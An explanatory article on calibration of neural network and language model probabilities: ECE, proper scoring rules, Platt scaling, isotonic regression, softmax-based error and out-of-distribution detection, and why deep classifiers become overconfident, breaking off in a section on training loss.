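# Calibration of neural network probabilities and the use of token probabilities as a sign of reliability

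## What it means for a network's probability to be calibrated

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities that a forecaster or model gives its outputs and how often those outputs turn out to be right. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where Glenn Brier published a way of scoring probability forecasts in 1950. If a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. Flach's tutorial *The Why and How of Classifier Calibration* applies the same standard to a spam filter. If the filter gives a group of emails a 70% probability of being spam, 70% of them should be spam.

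Nearly every neural network that classifies images or generates text already computes a probability for each output. Whether that probability is a useful sign of reliability depends on the network's calibration, which has varied with the kind of network and the way it was trained.

### From raw scores to probabilities

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and picks one of K classes for it. Its last layer produces one number per class. These numbers, the logits, can be positive or negative and have no fixed scale; a larger logit only means a better fit between class and input. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all of them:

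probability of class k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

With logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "fox", the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Bridle introduced the name softmax in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*. He wanted network outputs that a user could read as a probability distribution over classes, so they had to be positive and sum to one. The function he chose also preserves the order of the logits. A network can meet these conditions on every input and still be poorly calibrated, for example by assigning 0.99 to answers that are right half the time. Flach would call such outputs scores between 0 and 1, not probabilities.

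A language model applies the same function to text. Its classes are tokens, the words or pieces of words in its vocabulary. At each step it computes a logit for every token, and softmax turns the logits into a probability for each possible continuation. Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent, in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, which describes an early network of this kind, name the joint probability of a whole sequence of words as the thing to learn. The single steps supply it by multiplication. For an answer y of T tokens to a prompt x, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the formula

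p(y | x) = p(y_1 | x) × p(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × p(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_T−1)

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer. For example, a sentence of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a probability of 0.36. Researchers therefore often take the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of tokens. This gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which here is 0.95. It makes long and short answers comparable, but it is no longer the probability of any event.

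### Confidence, and what counts as correct

A classifier's confidence is usually its largest softmax output, the probability of the class it picks. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by the condition

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

If a network is calibrated, 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 are correct. If fewer are correct, the network is overconfident at that level, and if more are, it is underconfident. Calibration describes a population of cases, so a single wrong prediction at 0.8 doesn't show that the network is miscalibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, stress that the definition depends on the distribution of questions, and a model may well be calibrated on trivia but not on arithmetic.

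A classification is correct when the predicted class is the true one, so the condition applies only to the probability of the predicted class. Flach calls this confidence calibration and distinguishes it from two stricter conditions. Class-wise calibration requires the probability of each class, taken separately, to match how often that class occurs. Multi-class calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to match. For example, among all flowers for which a network outputs 70% setosa, 10% versicolor and 20% virginica, the three species should occur in those proportions. The three conditions are equivalent when there are only two classes. With more classes, the 70% can be accurate even if the remaining 30% is divided incorrectly among the other classes.

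For a token, the event is that the text continues with that token, which depends on wording as well as truth. In an example from Nakkiran and colleagues, a language model asked for the capital of France might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If people start their answers with "Paris" half the time, a probability of 0.5 for that first token is perfectly calibrated and doesn't indicate any doubt about which city is the capital. The probability of a token is the probability of an answer only when that token is the entire answer, as with the letter A, B, C or D in a multiple-choice test.

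A whole answer is correct if it passes some check. The usual checks, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, are an exact match with a reference answer, a program that passes its unit tests, and a verified final result in mathematics. The probability to compare with the result of the check is the total probability of all the strings that amount to the same answer. Nakkiran and colleagues estimate it by drawing many answers from the model, grouping them by meaning and counting each group. If seven draws in ten amount to "Paris", the confidence is 0.7. An essay prompt or an open request for advice has many different valid answers, so it is unclear what to count as correct and which strings to add up. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense treat that as an open problem.

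A score built from token probabilities may describe text very well without being a probability of correctness, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) gives this as a reason for care with measures that use it as one. A language model can also state its confidence in words ("I am 80% sure"). This is a separate signal from the token probabilities, and either can be well calibrated when the other is not.

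### The reliability diagram and the expected calibration error

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions at three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. If a network is perfectly calibrated, all its points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. Here the point for 0.55 is on the diagonal, the point for 0.75 is a little below it, and the point for 0.95 is well below it.

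The diagram does not show how many predictions stand behind each point, as Guo and colleagues note, and it is not a single number that one could put in a results table. The expected calibration error (ECE) is such a number. It averages the gaps and weights each by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of predictions in group m and N the total. In the example this is 0.5 × 0.11 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.07. The largest single gap, 0.11, has a name of its own, the maximum calibration error. Guo and colleagues recommend it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average.

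The ECE formula takes absolute values, so an ECE of 0.07 does not show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident. The classifier in the example is overconfident, because its mean confidence of 0.81 is higher than its accuracy of 0.74.

A network rarely outputs exactly the same confidence twice, so there are usually too few predictions at any one value, such as 0.9312, to measure how often they are correct. The analyst therefore sorts predictions into bins, typically ten or fifteen intervals of equal width, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each. Wider bins give steadier estimates but show less detail. Flach uses eight rain forecasts to show that moving the bin edges changes how well calibrated the forecasts appear, so the expected calibration error (ECE) depends partly on the analyst's choice of bins.

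### Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score

Two older measures need no bins because they score each prediction against its own outcome. One is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true label. Bridle motivates it by supposing that one draws a class at random according to the network's outputs, instead of taking the most probable class. The chance of drawing the true label for every training example is then the product of the probabilities given to the true labels, and maximizing that product is the same as minimizing the sum of their negative logarithms. NLL is also the usual training loss, where it is called cross-entropy.

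The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Many authors apply it only to the model's confidence in its prediction and whether that prediction was correct. The original version sums the squared differences over all classes, which doubles the score when there are two classes.

Both measures are lowest in expectation when the stated probability is the true one. Let an event have the true probability p, and let the stated probability be q. The expected Brier score is

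p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on q, and (q − p)² is zero only at q = p, so the expected Brier score is lowest there. The expected NLL is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its derivative with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative below p and positive above it, so the minimum is also at q = p. If p is 0.7, a stated probability of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21 and an expected NLL of 0.61. A stated probability of 0.9 raises them to 0.25 and 0.76.

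Some measures can be improved by exaggerating. If an event has probability p and the forecast is q, the mean absolute difference between forecast and outcome has the expected value p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. At p = 0.7, this is 0.42 for a forecast of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a forecast of 1, even though lower values are meant to indicate better forecasts. Statisticians call a measure strictly proper if only the true distribution gives the best expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show how much a wrong forecast worsens the expected score for a wide class of such measures. For the Brier score, the extra loss is the squared distance between the stated and true probabilities. For the logarithmic score, it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

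In practice, NLL and the squared difference differ most on confident errors. Giving the true class a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the NLL sum, and this amount grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, whereas the squared difference cannot exceed 1.

Training a network on NLL does not guarantee that it will be calibrated. The proof concerns the expected score over fresh cases, while training lowers the score on a finite set of examples, which a large network may simply fit.

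### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

A classifier that reports a confidence of 0.7 on every input and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. Yet its confidence is useless for finding the errors, since it is the same for right and wrong answers.

Flach uses two models to show that ECE alone can rank a worse classifier above a better one. Of thirty cases, twenty belong to one class and ten to the other. The first model outputs two thirds and one third every time, which gives it an ECE of 0 and an NLL of 0.64. The second model gives 0.9 to the true class in all thirty cases. Its ECE is 0.1 because its confidence is below its accuracy of 100%, but its NLL is lower, at 0.11.

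The constant classifier lacks discrimination, the ability of a confidence score to rank correct outputs above wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of correct outputs above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong outputs above it, as the threshold moves across all confidence values. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the area as the probability that a randomly drawn correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies that ties count half, which is why a constant confidence scores exactly 0.5.

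The table's 74 correct and 26 wrong predictions form 1,924 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. The correct prediction has the higher confidence in 945 pairs, and the confidences are equal in 624. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (945 + 312) / 1,924, or 0.65. Replacing the confidences 0.95 and 0.75 with the observed accuracies, 0.84 and 0.70, reduces the ECE on these predictions to zero but leaves the AUROC at 0.65, because the order has not changed. A correction that changes confidences without changing their order can therefore repair calibration, but it cannot make them better at distinguishing correct predictions from wrong ones.

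The term AUROC can confuse a reader because it has an older use in medical and other diagnostic work, where it often measures how well a model separates patients with a condition from patients without it. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026), for instance, computes it for each of six diagnostic categories against the rest and averages the results. In work on confidence, AUROC measures how well confidence scores separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

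The Brier score and NLL depend on both calibration and discrimination. In the example, the Brier score of confidence against correctness is 0.1865. Miscalibration contributes 0.0068 of this, which using the corrected values would remove. The remaining 0.1797 comes from the mixture of right and wrong answers at each confidence level, and only a more informative confidence or a more accurate classifier could reduce it. Gneiting and Raftery similarly describe the goal of forecasting as making forecasts as sharp (concentrated) as possible while keeping them calibrated.

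Researchers disagree about whether to report calibration or how well confidence scores rank answers. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC, which measures ranking, because its signals (confidence stated in words, and agreement among repeated answers) may rank answers well even when their values are poorly calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it doesn't show what a particular value means. A ranking is enough to pick the least certain tenth of a batch for checking, but deciding whether a single case is safe enough to act on requires the number itself to be right.

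Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model is less confident when it is wrong. Two models can both be right 90% of the time, while only one of them assigns lower confidence to the 10% it gets wrong.

### What people use a confidence score for

The most common use of calibrated probabilities is to hand doubtful cases to a person or another source of information. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its network is unsure whether there is an obstacle ahead. In automated health care, a diagnosis with low confidence should go to a doctor. The orthopaedic system mentioned above is built around such deferral, and its developers measure ECE because selective checking works only if confidence tracks reliability.

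Suppose a clinic accepts every prediction with confidence of at least 0.9 and has a doctor review the rest. Based on the figures in the table, it would expect errors in 5% of the accepted cases, but the actual error rate would be 16%.

A model's confidence can be low because the question is ambiguous, with several valid answers, or because the model lacks the knowledge to answer it. Standard calibration measures do not distinguish between these causes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend abstaining when the question is ambiguous and looking up more information when knowledge is missing.

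The best threshold for raising an alarm depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed case. If the probability of a positive case is p, raising the alarm has an expected loss of 4(1 − p) and staying silent has an expected loss of p. The two are equal at p = 0.8, so the alarm should sound only above 0.8. Flach's general rule sets the threshold at the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from both mistakes. If the losses change, the user can move the threshold without retraining the network. The threshold should also move if the classes become more or less common. For example, a network trained on equal numbers of each class but used where positives are four times as common as negatives needs a threshold of 0.2 if both mistakes are equally bad.

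All this assumes that the network's probabilities are calibrated. Suppose a false alarm carries a loss of 4 and a missed event a loss of 1. If an overconfident network outputs 0.85 when the true probability is 0.7, it triggers an alarm with an expected loss of 1.2, while not raising one would have had an expected loss of 0.7. When there are more than two classes and different mistakes carry different losses, calibration of the top class is not enough, because the decision depends on the probabilities of all the classes.

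Calibrated outputs also let engineers combine systems. Speech recognisers, one of the cases Guo and colleagues mention, combine a network that scores the sound with a language model that scores the words. Suppose the word could be "fifty" or "fifteen", and the language model gives "fifteen" 0.9 and "fifty" 0.1 based on the context. If the sound network gives "fifty" 0.8 and "fifteen" 0.2, multiplying the two sets of probabilities gives 0.08 for "fifty" and 0.18 for "fifteen", so the recogniser chooses "fifteen". If the sound network is overconfident and gives "fifty" 0.99, the products are 0.099 and 0.009, and the recogniser chooses "fifty" because the inflated probability outweighs the context, even though the sound evidence is no better than before.

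Language models that act as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks with little supervision, combine these uses in one pipeline. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, confidence determines whether the agent acts, asks the user or stops, and an overconfident mistake in one component passes into the next. Developers publish little that would help anyone set a rule for these decisions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. They offer this as an illustration, not a complete survey, and name OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 as an exception.

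## Two early tests of network outputs, 2005 and 2016

In the early 1990s, the argument for reading a network's outputs as probabilities was mainly mathematical. Among cases with the same input x, a fraction p belong to a given class. The training target for that class is 1 in these cases and 0 in the rest, but the network gives the same output y for every case with input x. As with the Brier score, the expected squared error is lowest when y equals p. Bridle used this result. Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, proved it for any number of classes and showed that cross-entropy leads to the same output.

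The proof assumes that the network can output the best value at every input. Richard and Lippmann expected good estimates in practice only if the network is complex enough, there is enough training data, and each class is as common in the training data as in use. In their tests on simulated problems with known probabilities, three kinds of network came close to the true values, and the estimates got worse with a smaller network or less data. They also warned that an output of 0.6 doesn't necessarily mean the network needs more training, since the classes may overlap at that input.

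Denker and LeCun (1990) were more cautious in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*. The outputs of a typical network of the time were not all positive and did not sum to one. Denker and LeCun proposed treating the trained network as a preprocessor and using its outputs in an ordinary statistical estimate of the class probabilities.

### Ten learning algorithms on eight problems

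In *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) measured how good the probabilities from ten learning algorithms were on eight real problems with two classes each. The algorithms were neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, naive Bayes, nearest neighbours, single decision trees and four ways of combining many trees (bagging, random forests, boosted trees and boosted stumps, which are trees with a single question). The problems included two from medicine, one from particle physics and one that involved telling the letter O from the rest of the alphabet. Every model learned from 4,000 cases and was tested on between 4,366 and 35,222 others.

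With two classes, a reliability diagram can plot the predicted probability of the positive class against the share of cases that are positive. A prediction near 0 is then as confident as one near 1.

Boosted trees were underconfident. Almost all their predictions lay in the middle of the range, so cases with a prediction somewhat above 0.5 were positive more often than predicted, and cases somewhat below 0.5 less often. This gave the diagram an S shape on seven of the eight problems. Boosted stumps and support vector machines had the same distortion. All three are maximum-margin methods, which are designed to keep the training cases as far as possible from the boundary between the classes.

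Naive Bayes had the opposite fault and pushed its predictions towards 0 and 1. It treats features as independent evidence, which they rarely are. *Beyond sigmoids* (Kull, Silva Filho and Flach, 2017) gives an extreme example in which all the features are copies of one another. If one feature correctly indicates a probability of 0.7 and appears three times in the data, naive Bayes counts the same evidence three times and outputs 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³), or 0.93.

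Random forests were well calibrated on some problems and slightly underconfident on others. A forest averages its trees' predictions, so it can output 0 only if every tree does. Near 0 or 1, a mistake by any one tree can only pull the average toward the middle.

For neural networks, the points lay close to the diagonal. Correction helped on only one problem, on types of forest cover, and only slightly. Bagged trees and logistic regression did about as well. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana point out that a network with a single output unit is a linear classifier on top of its hidden units, followed by a sigmoid. The sigmoid is the S-shaped function 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the form that softmax takes with two classes. A neural network therefore learns during training the kind of conversion that has to be added to a support vector machine afterwards.

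The diagrams show only the best-calibrated of many networks of different sizes for each problem. They are good evidence that a network trained on 4,000 cases can have well-calibrated outputs, but weaker evidence that a typical one will. The result did not hold for the deep image classifiers of the following decade, which Guo and colleagues found in 2017 to be overconfident.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

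Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana also tested two corrections that turn a trained model's score into a better probability. Both need labelled cases that the model did not train on. A model may separate its training cases perfectly, and a correction fitted to those cases would then output only 0 and 1.

Platt scaling passes the model's score z through a sigmoid with two adjustable numbers:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·z + b)))

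John Platt introduced Platt scaling in 1999 for support vector machines, whose scores can be any positive or negative number. In its sigmoid curve, a sets how steep the curve is, and b moves it left or right. The analyst chooses the values of a and b that minimize NLL on the held-out cases. To reduce overfitting, Platt replaced the labels 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme targets. With N₊ positive and N₋ negative cases, the targets are (N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2) and 1 / (N₋ + 2). For example, ten positives and thirty negatives give targets of 0.92 and 0.03.

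Kull and colleagues show that the sigmoid is exactly the right curve if the scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal variance. For example, if the two classes are equally common, their mean scores are 1 and −1, and the variance is 1, then a is 2, b is 0, and a score of 0.5 becomes a probability of 0.73.

If the scores have another shape, Platt scaling can make them worse. It can even harm a classifier that is already calibrated, because no choice of a and b returns every probability unchanged. This is consistent with the 2005 results for neural networks, where the fitted sigmoid pushed predictions away from 0 and 1 and made them slightly worse. The problem comes from using probabilities as z. If z is the network's logit instead, a = 1 and b = 0 return the original output.

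Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It fits the non-decreasing function with the smallest total squared difference from the labels. The usual procedure, the pair-adjacent violators algorithm, sorts the cases from lowest score to highest and starts with each label as its own estimate. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, it replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until no estimate is higher than the next. Here is an example with eight held-out cases.

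| Score | Label | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 |

The case at 0.20 has label 1 and the next has label 0, so both get their average of 0.5. The case at 0.45 has label 0, which is lower than 0.5, so all three get their average of one third. The case at 0.85 also has label 0, which is lower than the estimates for the two cases before it, so those three get their average of two thirds. The estimates now rise in four steps, and a new case with a score of 0.75 gets a probability of two thirds.

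The example also shows how isotonic regression overfits. The lowest and highest steps are each based on one case, yet the function outputs probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 there. If a later case with a score of 0.95 is negative, its NLL is infinite. The steps also create ties. Scores of 0.20 and 0.45 both become 0.33, which can reduce discrimination somewhat, although the function never reverses the order of two cases.

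Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana tested how much data each correction needs by varying the number of held-out cases from 32 to 8,192 and measuring the squared error of the corrected probabilities. Platt scaling did better with small sets, up to between 200 and 1,000 cases depending on the algorithm. From 1,000 cases on, isotonic regression was always as good or better. Platt scaling fits a sigmoid, which suits the S-shaped errors of boosted trees and support vector machines, so it helped them even with few cases, and isotonic regression needed more to match it. For naive Bayes, whose errors run in the opposite direction, isotonic regression did better once it had enough data.

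Both corrections barely improved the neural networks' probabilities even with thousands of held-out cases, and made them worse when the held-out set was small. Random forests, bagged trees and neural networks gave the best probabilities before correction, while boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines gave the best ones afterwards. Poor calibration was therefore no reason to discard a model, since boosted trees started with distorted probabilities and produced the best ones after correction using 1,000 labelled cases.

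Both methods are designed for two classes. If there are more, the analyst has to split the task into two-class problems, correct the probabilities for each and combine the results.

### The highest softmax probability as a warning sign

By 2016 networks were much larger, and researchers had collected many examples of confident mistakes. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) asked whether a network's confidence is still useful for ranking its predictions, even if its value is wrong. Their score is the largest softmax output, now known as the maximum softmax probability, and it needs no extra training or held-out data.

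In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested whether the highest probability a classifier gives to any class separates its correct answers from its errors. The image tasks were classifying handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) and small colour photographs in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). The text tasks were judging whether a film review is positive, sorting documents by topic, and labelling each word with its part of speech. Some of the text classifiers were very simple, such as a linear classifier on averaged word vectors.

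| Task | Test error | AUROC for finding errors | Mean confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.7% | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Film reviews | 11.9% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Newsgroup topics (15) | 7.3% | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| News topics (40) | 7.6% | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Parts of speech, newspaper | 3.7% | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Parts of speech, tweets | 12.6% | 0.89 | 0.69 |

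In every task the ranking was far better than guessing. But when errors are rare, a reviewer still gets many false alarms even if the AUROC is high. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged cases that are errors, averaged over thresholds. For the digits it was 48%, compared with 1.7% for random flagging. The score thus helps a great deal, but the network would have classified about half of the flagged digits correctly.

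Hendrycks and Gimpel take the last column as a sign that softmax probabilities are misleading at face value. The column is weak evidence of this, because a calibrated classifier can be just as confident on its errors. For example, a classifier that gave every digit a confidence of 0.983 and was right 98.3% of the time would have a mean confidence of 0.983 on its errors, higher than the 0.86 in the table.

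The stronger evidence comes from inputs that belong to none of the classes, where no answer can be correct. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random Gaussian noise to the digit classifier, its mean confidence was 0.91, although the probability that it had named the right digit was 0. Yet the AUROC for telling digits from noise was 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen digit got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. A high enough confidence threshold can therefore filter out much of the noise, even though the confidences are meaningless as probabilities. Confidence on noise is high partly because the softmax function uses exponentials, so a modest lead of one logit over the others produces a probability close to 1.

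Noise was one of many kinds of out-of-distribution input (input from a different source than the training data) in the study.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar input | AUROC | Mean confidence on unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Typeface characters | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 0.95 | 0.62 |
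| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 topics left out of training | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Newspaper text | Tweets | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Newspaper text | Weblogs | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| English speech | The same speech with street noise | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| English speech | Chinese speech | 0.85 | 0.64 |

The weblogs gave the worst result, which Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute to how closely weblogs resemble newspaper text. High confidence on weblogs is not necessarily a fault, because each word still has a part of speech and the network may well label it correctly.

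The speech recogniser outputs a "blank" symbol at most moments and a phone (a single speech sound) only occasionally. The blanks' high confidence made the score high almost everywhere, so Hendrycks and Gimpel had to leave out the blank's logit before computing softmax. They did not test whether the score could be used to find recognition errors, because a transcript can be partly right rather than simply right or wrong.

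A second speech network showed a limit of the method. Its error rate was 30.4% on speech with background noise, only slightly above the 29.7% on the ordinary test set. Across the noisy recordings and the Chinese speech, the softmax score reached an average AUROC of only 0.80. Hendrycks and Gimpel then trained an additional component that uses the network's internal layers and its reconstruction of the input, which raised the average to 0.97. The softmax score works best on unfamiliar inputs that also disrupt the classifier's predictions, so it is less able to detect noisy inputs when the network classifies them almost as accurately as clean ones.

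### Confidence far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a very common type of network has, by construction, the same weakness that the digit classifier showed with its 0.91 on noise. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network is a linear function of its input as long as the same units stay above zero, so the space of possible inputs divides into a finite number of regions, with one linear function in each.

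Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α moves it away from the origin in a straight line. Each region is convex, so a line that leaves a region never returns to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one of them. There, the differences between the logits grow linearly with α. With two classes and a difference of 0.1α, the confidence is 0.73 at α = 10, 0.993 at α = 50 and 0.99995 at α = 100. The confidence approaches 1 in almost every direction, provided that no two classes have the same linear function in the outer regions. Dividing all logits by a constant lowers the confidence at any point, but a larger α raises it again.

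Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until a network's confidence reached 0.999. The median scaling factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. The theorem does not strictly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. But even after Hein and colleagues forced the scaled images back into the permitted range, their four ordinary networks gave more than 98% of them a confidence above 0.95.

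Ranking by confidence can fail as well. Hein and colleagues searched near each noise image for the version with the highest confidence. Mean confidence on these images was 1.00 and the AUROC was at most 0.035 for all four networks, so noise almost always ranked above real test images. They then trained new networks to give low confidence on such noise. For CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC on adversarial noise to 0.999. It also raised the AUROC on photographs of house numbers, which were not used in this training, from 0.85 to 0.98, but made no difference on CIFAR-100, whose photographs are similar to those in CIFAR-10. Accuracy hardly changed. As the theorem requires, even the new CIFAR-10 network became highly confident when inputs were scaled up far enough, reaching 0.999 at a median factor of 45.

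### How the baseline compares with newer detectors

Hendrycks and Gimpel offered their score as a baseline, and many methods soon beat it on some data. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, which divides the logits by a constant and slightly alters the input to widen the confidence gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, ODIN cut the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%.

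Gains of this size did not appear in every test. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark that runs many detectors under the same conditions, *ODIN* beat the 2016 baseline on ImageNet when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training classes, with an AUROC of 0.895 against 0.852. When they were similar to the training classes, the baseline was slightly ahead, at 0.760 against 0.748. On CIFAR-10, the baseline's lead on similar images was larger, at 0.880 against 0.829. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) had already called the baseline "nontrivial to surpass". Averaging several networks also tends to beat it, according to results collected in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021).

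Researchers still use the maximum softmax probability as a reference point in 2026. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) starts from it in a test on images of plant diseases, and *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) uses it as one of the baselines for networks that make predictions from tables of data. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* also describes a weakness of softmax that is unrelated to ReLUs. The probabilities must sum to one, so an image that fits one class badly and the others even worse can still get high confidence. One alternative in the paper gives each of the five classes a separate yes-or-no output.

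Newer detectors often use the network's internal features instead of its final probabilities. One family uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes, relative to their normal spread. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested 21 detectors on images from ImageNet's own validation set. For every network, a Mahalanobis detector was the best or within 2.3 points of the best. Even so, the best combination of network and detector accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar images at the threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar ones. One network accepted an average of 21.2% of unfamiliar images on older benchmarks and 65.0% on this one. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports a similar drop in performance for several types of detector when the training images all come from one narrow field, such as medical scans.

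The newer methods thus beat the softmax score on standard benchmarks, but they have not solved the problem that score was meant to solve. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that the difficulty is more basic, because detectors built on a classifier's outputs or features do not measure whether an input comes from a new source. The second speech network of 2016 is an example. Its softmax outputs reflected how hard a recording was to classify, and the added noise had barely changed that difficulty.

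## The 2017 finding that deep image classifiers are overconfident

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that small neural networks were well calibrated. Twelve years later, Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, with a newer 110-layer residual network (ResNet) on CIFAR-100. In a ResNet, groups of layers add their result to their input, which makes very deep networks easier to train. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy, and its ECE was 4.85%. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy, and its ECE was 16.53%.

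The difference was smaller on CIFAR-10, where LeNet had an ECE of 3.0% and the ResNet 4.6%. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, two deep networks had ECEs of 5.5% and 6.3%. Several text classifiers had ECEs of 6.6% to 8.0%, so the problem was not specific to images.

Two classifiers, one for house numbers and one for news articles, had an ECE below 1%. They were wrong only 2% and 3% of the time, which limited how overconfident they could be on average. If a classifier is right 98% of the time, its mean confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most two percentage points.

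### Depth, width, batch normalization and weight decay

Guo and colleagues then varied one property of a network at a time. To test depth, they added layers to a ResNet with 64 filters per layer. To test width, they added filters to a 14-layer ResNet. On CIFAR-100, both changes tended to reduce classification error but substantially raised the ECE. Even the smallest networks in the comparison were somewhat miscalibrated.

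Batch normalization rescales the values inside a network, which makes deep networks easier to train. Adding it to a six-layer network slightly improved accuracy but worsened calibration, whatever the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment).

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had once been the main protection against overfitting, but by 2017 engineers used little of it, partly because batch normalization seemed to make it unnecessary. In a 110-layer ResNet, increasing weight decay improved calibration, and continued to do so well beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy. An engineer who tunes weight decay for accuracy alone will therefore use too little for good calibration.

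In the networks that Guo and colleagues trained, overconfidence grew with capacity and with weaker regularization (measures against overfitting). They say they cannot claim that these factors caused the overconfidence. They also could not say how batch normalization affects the final probabilities.

### How training raises confidence

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" suggests that the overconfidence comes from the training loss. The NLL of a training example is zero only if the network gives the true label a probability of exactly 1, which softmax never reaches. Even after a network classifies nearly all training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by making the logits larger, which raises the confidence of every prediction.

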